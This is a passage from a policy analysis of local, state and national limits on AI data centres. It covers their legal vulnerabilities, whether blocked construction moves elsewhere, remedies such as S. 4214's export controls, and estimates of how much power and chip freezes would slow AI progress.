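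Banks acting for the bondholders of three of the plants sued. In *Continental Illinois National Bank v. Washington* (1983), a federal appeals court held that applying the initiative to those plants violated the contracts clause, because voters could have stopped the supply system from keeping its commitments to bondholders about financing and completing them. The decision left the requirement in place for future projects. The supply system still finished only one of the five plants, mainly because of rising costs and weak demand for electricity.

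The initiative's sponsors tried to appeal, but the US Supreme Court dismissed their case because they lacked standing, meaning a sufficient legal stake of their own. Trenton's residents could face the same obstacle if the city lost and chose not to appeal. Neighbours who can show that noise or exhaust would harm them have a better claim to standing than people who only sponsored the measure.

Data-centre developers mostly raise private money, so the contracts clause matters mainly where a public body has made them a promise, as Trenton did when it agreed to sell land and cut taxes. If voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, stopped the city's data-centre bonds after investors had bought them, that would raise much the same problem as Initiative 394. Port Washington's ordinance largely avoids the issue because it governs only future tax districts.

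#### Due process and equal protection

Due process requires fair procedures and rules that are not arbitrary. Equal protection requires a government to have a reason for treating similar owners differently. Federal courts usually uphold a rule if they can find any rational basis for it, unless it affects a fundamental right or a protected group. Strain on the electricity grid would probably qualify as a rational basis.

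In *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976), the US Supreme Court also upheld an Ohio city's rule that 55% of voters had to approve any rezoning. The court held that voters may keep such legislative decisions for themselves. The ruling supports voter-approval rules like Grove City's, although it doesn't protect an arbitrary result.

Developers are still bringing these claims. A cryptocurrency-mining company has sued Hawkins, Tennessee, on both grounds. In New Jersey, Hexa Builders is seeking $300 million from Monroe Township. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the company argues the township treated its data centre worse than warehouses and other heavy water users of similar size. The company also claims that a data-centre ban violates free speech, which is a much less familiar argument in zoning cases.

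Even a weak claim can change local policy. A township that expects to win may still settle because it can't risk a $300 million judgment or afford years of legal fees.

Procedural mistakes are often easier to prove. Thor Equities sued Urbana, Ohio, days after its council reversed zoning changes that had allowed data centres on the company's 230-acre site, according to Peak of Ohio's *Thor Equities files federal lawsuit against Urbana over data center project*. The company alleges that the city broke state and local law by reversing them, according to WYSO's *Urbana backed down from rules paving way for big data centers* (2026).

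#### Interstate commerce

States may not favour their own businesses over those of other states without a very strong reason. Courts normally uphold a rule that treats both alike unless its burden on interstate trade clearly outweighs its local benefits. A ban on every data centre above 25 MW should pass this test, since it applies wherever the developer is based.

A shared budget is riskier in court because officials choose who gets the capacity. If the example state reserved 100 MW of its 500 MW for companies based there, an outside company could argue that this was plain discrimination. A reservation for hospitals and universities would be safer if institutions from other states could also apply. An American state that scored companies partly on what they would do for the local economy, as Singapore does, could face a similar challenge.

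#### Federal override

Federal law prevails over conflicting state and local law. The federal government regulates wholesale electricity sales and interstate transmission, so a state that tried to control either through its data-centre budget could lose in court. States have traditionally regulated local land use and the terms of retail electricity service, so they have a stronger legal position in those areas.

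Congress could still override local limits. Britschgi points to the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which leaves towns much of their control over where mobile-phone towers go but bars them from effectively prohibiting mobile service. A similar law for data centres could let a county choose the site but make a budget of zero illegal.

### Drafting a measure that can survive

The best time to act is before officials issue permits or, in states that protect applicants, before developers apply. Trenton voted almost 11 months after the city issued Prologis's zoning certificate. A council can briefly halt permits while campaigners prepare a permanent measure. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. Most of the halts adopted in 2026 are much shorter, and they may still come too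 late for a project like K-Nova's.

The measure should state what happens to projects already under way. For instance, it could let a project continue if the developer already had a building permit and had started construction when campaigners filed the petition. Using the filing date as the cutoff instead of election day discourages developers from rushing to build before the vote, although a court may still protect permits that the city lawfully issued between the two dates.

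An infrastructure budget also has to specify whether projects with vested rights count towards the total. If those projects need 300 MW and count towards a 500 MW budget, new projects can compete for the remaining 200 MW. If they don't count, 800 MW can connect in total.

Specific findings help a court see why the limit exists. Wording like "to protect public health and safety" failed in Ashville, where the court also refused to consider reasons the village gave only afterwards. A better finding would be that the local substation has 40 MW to spare and two proposed data centres would need 300 MW. It would also help answer a claim like Hexa's, because an ordinary warehouse of the same size uses far less power.

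A measure must stay within the powers of the body that adopts it. A town can normally use its zoning powers to limit buildings, but a cap on the electricity a utility may deliver is safer as a state law. Campaigners should put any untested idea, such as Wilmington's citizen lawsuits, in a separate petition so that the rest can still reach the ballot. In a county like Frederick, where officials doubt that a referendum is lawful, campaigners should get independent legal advice before collecting 24,000 signatures.

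Drafters should also plan for the possibility that the city won't want to defend the result in court. Where state law allows it, the measure could require the city to hire independent counsel and appeal a ruling against the measure. Neighbours with a direct stake should be ready to join the case from the start, with evidence of how the project would affect their homes.

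## Whether construction moves elsewhere

A company that can't build in one place often looks for another, so a local limit usually reduces the total amount of AI infrastructure by less than the capacity it blocks. How much less is unknown. Several organisations count cancelled US projects, worth at least $260 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but none appears to have published how much of that capacity developers built elsewhere. The best-documented case of movement is the Malaysian state of Johor, which had about 10 MW of data centres in early 2021 and now has plans for thousands of MW, partly because neighbouring Singapore had paused construction.

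### The displacement formula

Displacement is the share of refused capacity that companies build somewhere else. If d is that share:

net reduction = capacity refused × (1 − d)

Developers in the example state want to build 1,500 MW a year and the budget allows 500 MW, so the state refuses 1,000 MW. If we assume that companies rebuild 80% of the refused capacity elsewhere, the net reduction is 200 MW a year. It would be 500 MW if they rebuilt 50%, and 50 MW if they rebuilt 95%.

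Under the Berkeley forecast, US data centres add about 17,000 MW of grid connections a year, so 200 MW is 1.2% of national growth. The IEA's latest projection for 2030 implies about 24,000 MW a year worldwide if sites use half their connections, so 200 MW is less than 1% of world growth. The two totals are close because the IEA expects slower growth than the Berkeley researchers do. Even if no construction moved elsewhere, the state would reduce US growth by only about 6%.

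### Between towns and counties

Local opposition ended two US data-centre projects in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (Smolaks, 2026) cites these counts from Heatmap, an energy news and research company. The 25 projects totalled 4.7 GW, according to Energy Central's *Local Pushback, Canceled Data Centers Surged in 2025*.

The pace of cancellations rose sharply in 2026. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts about half of the year's $260 billion in the third quarter and finds that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that the firm Relae counted only $64 billion for the same quarter. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects Relae counted and stopped four with zoning bans,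 and developers withdrew the other five. Part of the gap between the two totals may arise because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

Neither total measures lost AI capacity, because some of these projects would have failed anyway. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres and chips, says that delivering a data centre can take more than four years after buying the land. It often finds that the largest announced campuses are at a very early stage, and that some developers have not ordered the equipment with the longest waiting times. A cancelled project would also have spread its spending over several years, so comparing $260 billion with the $800 billion or more that the largest companies expect to spend this year is misleading. In May, Fortune (2026) estimated that blocked projects equalled 8% to 20% of one year's capital spending, and judged that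 the big companies could absorb this.

Less is known about what developers did next. The AI Now Institute cites a project that met opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, and moved across the state line to Mississippi, where it affects the same air and water. That is nearly complete displacement, and the people who objected gained very little.

In other cases, it is still unclear whether construction will move. Two developers, Compass and QTS, planned 23 million square feet of data centres beside a Civil War battlefield in Prince William County, Virginia. Courts voided the rezonings because the county had mishandled its public notices, and both companies had withdrawn by July 2026, according to Data Center Frontier's *When Buildability Breaks*. QTS said Virginia remained an important market, but Tom's Hardware reported in April that neither company had said where the capacity would go. In East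 Texas, Diode Ventures dropped a site after thousands of residents signed a petition, and told The Texas Tribune (2026) that it would go ahead only with sites that suited community priorities and met other criteria. These companies intend to keep building, but their statements don't show how many megawatts they will replace, or when.

Researchers have paid more attention to the places that refused data centers than to where the projects may have gone. Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) covers 46 cancelled, stalled or withdrawn projects and analyses the concerns and make-up of the communities around them. To measure displacement, a researcher would have to track the customer instead of the developer. A cloud company that loses a planned data hall in Virginia may lease one in Georgia from a different landlord, and no public record links the two. The company may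 also have planned to lease the Georgia hall regardless of what happened in Virginia.

The business groups that fought Janesville's referendum rule were probably right that some investment will go elsewhere, since a developer can avoid the rule by buying farmland outside the city. That hurts a city that wants tax revenue and a cleaned-up factory site. But because projects can move, the rule does little to slow AI. Opponents who predict that every project will move can't consistently blame the rule for a national shortage of computing.

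### Between US states

New York's executive order is the obvious test of whether construction moves between states, but it is too recent to have produced a result. It is less than five months old, and a project that left New York in July would still be looking for land and power. Data Center Frontier wrote that investment might shift to neighbouring states if the review dragged on, but that this "remains to be seen".

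New York is also an awkward test because it wasn't attracting many data centres before the moratorium. It has the second-highest commercial electricity rate in North America, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Nearly 12 GW of data-centre requests were in the state's interconnection queue in May, but Bisnow values the development pipeline at $10 billion, which would build about 1 GW at the $10 million per megawatt quoted in Janesville. Much of the queue may therefore have been speculative projects that nobody was going to build, in which case the moratorium could not have moved them elsewhere.

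Some developers have stayed. In December, Stream Data Centers was still pursuing a 500 MW project in western New York, near the homeland of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation, according to Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project*.

Texas would normally be a natural destination. Its governor, Greg Abbott, said in late 2025 that he wanted the state to become an "epicenter of AI development". But on 3 August 2026 he ordered the state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to pause new data-centre connections until it had audited the projects' power use, water use and tax breaks. On 21 September he extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). The energy analysts BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit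 Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*), which is about four times New York's whole queue.

The Texas pause could delay about 300 large data centres but did not cover many other projects, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). Part of it ended quickly, as environmental regulators had resumed reviewing permits by 18 November, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Walton reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026) that ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December. A developer who left New York for Texas in August would have been delayed by some months but could probably still have built the project.

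Opposition at the next site may matter more over time. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, voted to pause new applications (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*). By August more than 100 local governments had adopted bans or restrictions (McGuireWoods, *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, 2026).

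TechRepublic's *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built* predicts that developers will relocate if communities are too hostile, and names Texas, Alaska, Ohio, Pennsylvania, West Virginia and the Canadian province of Alberta as places that want them. Building has since become harder in three of these places. Texas had its pause, Ohio's voters passed 11 full or partial bans in November, and Pennsylvania adopted rules that its governor called the strictest in the nation. Each new limit leaves refused projects fewer places to go, which makes the older limits more effective.

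### From Singapore to Johor

Johor lies across a narrow strait from Singapore, which stopped approving data centres in 2019 and has released only small amounts of capacity since 2022. Most published figures for Johor include planned sites as well as working ones.

| Date | Johor (MW) | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2021 | 10 | Total capacity | w.media |
| February 2024 | Over 1,500 | Running, under construction, committed and early-stage | DC Byte |
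| Mid-2025 | 5,800 | Total, including 2,000 MW of new announcements | The Star |
| August 2026 | 8,542 | Incoming pipeline | TechRepublic |

The table's sources are w.media's *Johor*, a report by the market analysts DC Byte (2024), The Star's *Low data centre vacancy in Johor even as capacity doubles* (2025) and TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026). They use different definitions, so the table shows the direction of growth more reliably than its rate.

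Much less capacity is running. The property firm JLL estimates that all of Malaysia had about 1,025 MW in operation at the end of 2025 and forecasts 2,100 MW for the end of 2026, according to NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026* (2026). Another 1,500 MW was under construction in Johor.

DC Byte attributes Johor's rise to demand that Singapore turned away, and the dates fit reasonably well. Johor still had almost nothing two years into the pause, and developers need about that long to find land and start building. But the growth continued long after Singapore lifted the pause, during a worldwide boom in AI. Malaysia also worked to attract the industry. It cut the time to connect a data centre to the grid from more than three years to 12 months, according to Fortune (2025). Sum Chun Kit, a manager at JLL Malaysia, says Johor is no longer just a spillover market.

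Singapore had about 1,400 MW of data centre capacity in 2024. If all of Malaysia's 1,025 MW had been displaced from Singapore, then without the pause Singapore's capacity would have grown by nearly three-quarters more, which seems unlikely on an island short of land, water and energy. The pause probably started Johor's market and sent it some large customers, while cheap land, quick connections and AI demand drove the rest of its growth.

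Displacement can also exceed 100%. A company that would have built 50 MW in Singapore might build 100 MW in Johor because land and power cost less there. Singapore's pause could therefore have increased the region's total, although nobody has shown that it did. Johor now faces some of Singapore's problems. TechRepublic reports constraints on Johor's grid, growing demand for water and a vacancy rate of 0.7% in shared data centres.

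### What slows a move, and whether delay matters

A developer who moves usually joins another interconnection queue and has to win over another community. The equipment may also be hard to get. In January the turbine maker GE Vernova had an 83 GW backlog of orders for gas power, according to Power 107's *Surge in gas-fired power for data centers, with Texas leading*.

Distance from users matters less for AI than for some other computing. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through optical fibre to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away and back. That delay can matter to a stock trader, but hardly to someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot to answer. Training doesn't need to be near users at all, so it is the easiest AI work to move, and it is also the work that worries people who want to slow AI.

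Moving a project abroad depends on chip supply. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. A developer can move a rejected project to Malaysia, for example, only while the US government allows the chips to be exported there.

Delay can reduce total capacity even if companies eventually rebuild most of what a state refuses. Suppose companies rebuild 80% of the example state's refused capacity elsewhere, but two years late. After five years the state has refused 5,000 MW, and companies have replaced 80% of the first three years' refusals, or 2,400 MW. That leaves 2,600 MW missing, compared with 1,000 MW without the delay. The extra 1,600 MW stays missing as long as the state keeps refusing projects at this rate, and companies make it up within two years after the state stops.

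Delays are common even without a vote. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 110 data-centre projects due to open in 2025 were late.

How much a delayed building reduces computing depends on whether chips or powered buildings are scarcer. In May, Fortune reported that the credit-rating agency Moody's considered chip shortages a tighter near-term constraint than local opposition. When chips are scarce, a company can install them in whichever hall is ready, so it may lose little or no computing if one hall is unavailable. If powered buildings are scarce instead, chips sit in storage until another site opens. A shortage of ready buildings seems to have led to Microsoft's spending cut in October. A refusal during such a shortage would slow AI more than the same refusal during a chip shortage.

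### Leaving the public grid

A company that generates its own power can sometimes avoid a limit without moving. The August pause in Texas applied to grid connections, and it drew attention to an option ERCOT already offered. The law firm Beatty Wozniak (2026) explains that a site with its own gas turbines or solar panels can accept an enforceable limit on how much power it takes from the grid. The limit reduces the site's need for new transmission lines, one of Abbott's concerns.

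Developers responded quickly to the Texas data-centre pause. New Project Media's *Texas data center pause garners industry support* reports that NRG Energy disclosed a 1.2 GW data-centre deal that includes a gas plant, which would generate more power than the data centre is expected to use. Most of the industry welcomed the pause because it would separate credible projects from speculative ones. That would help grid planners, but it may do little to reduce what companies eventually build.

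| Limit | Does it cover a site with its own gas plant? |
|---|---|
| Town ban or site veto | Yes, because it covers the building |
| Pause on grid connections | No, if the site stays off the grid |
| Halt on environmental permits | Usually, because the generators need air permits |
| Higher electricity rates for data centres | Only for the power that the site buys |
| Cap on peak demand from all sources | Yes, with a meter on every generator |
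| S. 4214's national halt | Yes, because it applies whatever the power source |
| Cap on chips or operations | Yes |

Abbott's September order closed much of the gap in his August order, since a gas plant needs an environmental permit. But it covered permits "sought by data center projects", so it might not have applied to a separate power company applying for a permit to build the plant next door. A drafter could avoid this by covering any generator built mainly to supply a data centre.

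On-site power can protect households from the cost of new lines while leaving neighbours with the exhaust. It does nothing to slow AI.

### Remedies and their costs

#### Agreements between states

Suppose half of the 800 MW that leaves the example state each year would go to three neighbouring states. If all three adopt limits strict enough to keep those projects out, and the projects are not built elsewhere, displacement falls from 80% to 40% and the net reduction rises from 200 MW to 600 MW.

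States that share a grid have a reason to agree on data-centre limits even if they don't care about AI. A project that moves from one state on the PJM grid to another still competes for much of the same power supply. Several north-eastern states already jointly cap power-plant emissions through matching state laws under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative. A data-centre agreement could work the same way, although a formal compact that encroached on federal power would need the consent of Congress.

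States that join the agreement give up investment, and states that stay out gain from it. A member could also leave as soon as a developer offered to build a large enough campus there. Members could reduce the temptation by sharing the revenue from an auction of capacity, but voters would have to accept that some of the money goes to other states.

#### Export controls in S. 4214

A national halt would stop companies from moving construction to another state. AI Now favours a national halt for this reason, pointing out that a data centre in one town can raise bills across a utility's whole service region. Companies could still build abroad, which is why the U.S. Senate bill combines its halt with export controls.

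The bill would require the Commerce Secretary to ban exports of chips, and of computers, networking equipment and storage containing them, if the buyer meant to use them in an AI data centre or to train or run AI at scale. The ban would apply to any country without laws on safety approval, workers and data centres comparable to those the bill demands from Congress. It would also cover shipments between foreign countries and transfers within one, so a Malaysian broker couldn't buy restricted chips and resell them to a local AI company.

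Few countries, if any, have such laws, so the ban would initially cover almost all of them, including close allies. The United States would not meet the test either, since Congress hasn't passed those laws, which is why the halt exists. American chip companies would lose most of their foreign AI customers, and their domestic customers could not build or upgrade.

The controls would be powerful because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. But they would not affect hardware already abroad, and officials would have to track chips that mostly come from factories in Taiwan. They would also give every other country a strong reason to develop its own suppliers. Current federal policy encourages exports instead. AI Now lists a programme that promotes AI exports, and sales deals the administration has brokered with other governments.

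#### International limits

If all the countries that can build large data centres shared a limit, a project refused in one could not move to another. The drafts by MIRI's researchers and by Anthony Aguirre both start with the United States and China for this reason. Such an agreement would require each government to let outsiders verify its chips and data centres, including some used for military work. No city or state can create one by a vote, but a series of votes might persuade national politicians that the public wants one.

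### The objection that China would gain

President Trump and others who see data centres as part of an international race regard China as the main rival. The strongest version of their case is that advanced AI will decide which country leads in weapons, cyber defence, science and industry. America's main advantage is computing, because it has better chips and the most money to buy them. China generates more than twice as much electricity, builds power plants faster and doesn't let a county vote stop a national project. If America stopped building, it would give up the one resource in which it leads, while China kept building. Powerful AI would still arrive, but an authoritarian government would control it. If AI also speeds up AI research, even a short Chinese lead could become permanent, and the United States would have nothing left to bargain with when it wanted safety rules.

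Some people who worry about AI accept part of this argument. The findings of S. 4214 quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. The bill cites both men in support, but its halt would start immediately, regardless of what other countries did.

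This argument is weak against most of the limits adopted so far. If 80% of the example state's refused capacity goes to other American states, the country loses 200 MW out of 17,000 MW of yearly growth, which is far too little to decide a race with China. The argument is a serious objection to a long national halt. Supporters of S. 4214 can reply that the bill would also cut off China's legal supply of American hardware. That would slow China for a while, but China makes its own AI chips, and each year of the halt would give its manufacturers more time to catch up.

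Supporters can also question whether anyone would win the race. MIRI's researchers expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, whichever country builds it. In their view, a Chinese lead is no worse than an American one, and both governments have a reason to stop. People who think companies can probably control such systems will not find this persuasive.

A law could start the halt only when China accepts limits that inspectors can check, which would meet the condition that Hassabis and Amodei set. The United States would not give up any advantage before then. But the Chinese government could prevent the halt by refusing those limits, and American voters who wanted a halt would have no say in that decision.

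## Whether a limit slows AI capabilities

On a simple calculation, a year of AI progress would take about 18 months under a freeze on electricity at every AI data centre, and about 23 months under a freeze on both electricity and chips. This assumes that nothing moves elsewhere. The delay could be much longer if better training methods depend on growing compute, as some recent research suggests. It could also be shorter in the first year or two, because companies can move installed chips from serving customers to training new models.

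### Power, chips and methods

A model's capabilities depend on how much computation goes into training it and how well the developer uses that computation. Researchers combine the two in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If new methods let a developer match last year's model with a third of the operations, effective compute triples even if the chips do no more work. Its yearly growth is roughly:

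growth in power × growth in computing per watt × growth in the efficiency of methods

According to *AI energy use*, a summary by the research group Epoch AI, the power needed to train leading models was doubling every year as of 2025. The energy efficiency of the hardware was improving by about 40% a year. By a common estimate, better methods triple effective compute each year. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by 2 × 1.4 × 3, or 8.4, each year. If a law stops power from growing, the yearly factor falls to 1.4 × 3, or 4.2.

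Halving the annual growth factor from 8.4 to 4.2 slows growth by about a third rather than half, because a developer then needs about 18 months instead of 12 to achieve 8.4-fold growth.

OpenAI's growth supports the figure for chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's power capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, while its computing capacity grew about 17-fold. Computing per watt therefore rose by about a third each year.

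More power and better chips explain only part of the growth in training compute. Together they would increase it by a factor of 2.8 each year (2 × 1.4), but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth for leading language models at a factor of five each year since 2020. Longer training runs explain part of the difference. A power limit wouldn't prevent longer runs, but a company can't keep lengthening them for many years without delaying its models.

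The figure for methods is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, all roughly three- to fourfold a year. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold, but this is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that another model has already reached. A follower can train on the leader's outputs, so catching up may be much quicker than advancing.

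| Yearly gain from methods | Growth with no limit | Growth with power frozen | Growth with power and chips frozen | Time to make a normal year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5.6× | 2.8× | 2× | 20 months (power), 30 months (both) |
| 3× | 8.4× | 4.2× | 3× | 18 months (power), 23 months (both) |
| 10× | 28× | 14× | 10× | 15 months (power), 17 months (both) |
| 50× | 140× | 70× | 50× | 14 months (power), 15 months (both) |

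The faster methods improve on their own, the less a limit on hardware matters.

A budget that allows some construction slows progress less than a freeze, but its effect grows over time. If a country's AI sites draw 20 GW and voters allow another 4 GW a year, power grows by 20% in the first year but only 11% in the fifth.

### What a ban on upgrading adds

Under a power limit alone, owners can keep adding computing capacity by installing more efficient chips. S. 4214, the U.S. Senate bill, would stop this by banning upgrades. Without the factor of 1.4 for more efficient chips, the calculation gives threefold growth a year, all from better methods.

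The factor of 1.4 is too high for the first year of a power freeze, though. An owner would have to replace every chip within the year to get 40% more computing from the same electricity. If chips last six years and the owner replaces a sixth of them each year, the gain in the first year is about 7%. After six years, the same power supports 3.8 times as much computing. A ban on upgrading chips therefore adds little to a one-year freeze, but it adds a great deal if the freeze is long.

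New chips may matter sooner for the largest models, because a company can install them at its biggest site first. Its next training run can then grow faster than its average capacity. Scarce power would also give owners a strong reason to replace chips early.

### How much compute new methods need

The calculation so far assumes that a limit on hardware does not affect the development of new methods. But researchers need compute to test new methods, so a strict enough limit might slow their development too. Barnett studied this in 2025 by working out how much compute went into past innovations.

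He catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous datasets. All were used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models they were built on. For each one, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper's experiments and recorded the hardware.

Some of the innovations took very little computation to develop. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight GPUs. One H100 running at 40% of its full speed could do that in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations, because their inventors only had to show that the same mathematics could run more efficiently. Some of these nine still needed many chips. Developing ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among many processors,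 took hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

Barnett then counted how many innovations would have fit under various caps. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out about half of them. So would a cap of eight H100s, far fewer than the 15,000 that the 25 MW site described earlier could hold. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow progress in methods.

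Barnett's estimates are probably too low in one respect, because published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that showed a method still worked in larger models. They are probably too high in another, because researchers with little compute would have used it more carefully. His sample also excludes the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Caps may also have more effect in future. The compute used to develop each new innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels may slow progress. The MIRI draft agreement, which he helped write, would allow only 16 H100s outside monitored sites.

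### Methods that need scale to pay off

Barnett's count treats every innovation as equally important, so losing half of them might reduce progress by much more or much less than half. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the contributions of particular innovations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time, they found that most had each saved less than half the compute.

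They found a much larger effect when they compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design for language models, at several sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If this trend holds at the amounts of compute developers used in 2023, the move to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. That move and a better balance between model size and training data together account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

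On this account, much of the progress that seems to come from many new ideas came from applying more compute to a few good ones. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow progress in methods.

Their evidence comes from very small models, and Ho objects that they extrapolate the trend across about five orders of magnitude. Writing in February 2026, he also points out that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

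In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Measured together, the two changes raised efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year.

That figure describes progress at a fixed amount of compute. If methods improved by a factor of only 1.57 a year during a freeze on power and chips, progress that normally takes one year would take nearly five. But the experiment omits reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error after pretraining, and Patel and Han attribute many of the past two years' gains to it. The five-year figure is therefore best read as an upper estimate.

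### Where the studies disagree

Barnett and Gundlach et al. differ more in their conclusions than in their results. The transformer took little compute to invent but is most valuable in large training runs. Under a strict compute cap, a small team could still have invented it, but nobody could have trained the models that made it so important.

The main disagreement is about whether researchers can recognise a good method from small experiments. If they can, a cap still leaves them with plenty of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues think some of the best methods look unimpressive in small tests. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, describing the opposite problem, in which many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. AI companies use a lot of compute for testing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues,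 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

More or better researchers might make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated an elasticity of substitution from how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A value above one means researchers can replace compute fairly easily, and a value near zero means adding either one helps little without more of the other.

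The simpler model gives an estimate of 2.58. Assuming that experiments have to grow along with the largest models lowers the estimate to about zero. Both estimates come from the same 27 observations, so the data can't show which assumption is right.

One especially doubtful input is Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research used a third as much compute as training at every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that implies research used nine times as much compute as training, although the two sources may define training differently.

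Whether researchers can replace experiments matters even more as AI systems take over research. If they can, a company could run huge numbers of AI researchers and keep progressing on a fixed stock of chips. Otherwise, the AI researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, just as people do. AI researchers also run on chips, so a compute limit restricts how many can work at once, though this restriction loosens as software improves. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing supported nearly twice as much agent work.

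Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI can already speed up its own improvement without more people or compute. This would require each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly calculate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this effect is growing. If hardware were frozen now, AI progress would therefore probably not keep accelerating on its own, but it might if the freeze came several years from now.

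### Moving chips from customers to training

A limit on new capacity leaves existing chips in place, and their owners can move them from serving customers to research and training. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, so moving everything to research and training would have doubled the compute for that work. At OpenAI's recent fourfold annual growth, that doubling would otherwise take about six months. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers, so a complete shift would have increased its research and development compute by about two-thirds.

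A company could enlarge a single training run much more by also stopping its experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that several companies spend most of their research compute on other work. If OpenAI's final runs still took 10% of its research compute, they would use 5% of its total. Putting all of its compute into one run would make that run 20 times larger, which equals about 22 months of growth at a rate of five times a year. But the company would have to stop serving about a billion users and give up the experiments that improve its methods.

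The leading developers could also rent chips from everyone else. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceX's xAI used about 6.1 million of them. If these five had taken the whole supply, they would have had 2.6 times as much compute, an increase that takes about eight months when compute quadruples each year.

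Companies would probably move only some of these chips. Demand for AI output already appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and a freeze would push prices up further, making it more profitable to serve customers. A company that abandoned its customers would also lose the income it needs to outbid others for chips.

Still, a short halt could leave ordinary users worse off while the training of new models continued. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services." To prevent this, a legislature could also limit how much compute companies use for research, as California's SB 27 would. Without such a rule, companies can offset much of a one-year freeze by reallocating chips, but less of a five-year freeze, because they can move the same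 chips only once.

### From the vote to the next model

Building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years, according to Epoch AI. A law that exempts projects already under construction would therefore have little effect on capacity for about two years. If training compute kept growing fivefold each year, it would be 25 times larger by the time the limit began to restrict it. Developers would then need several more months to train and test a model. Voters who approved such a law in November 2028 might see no difference in new models until 2031.

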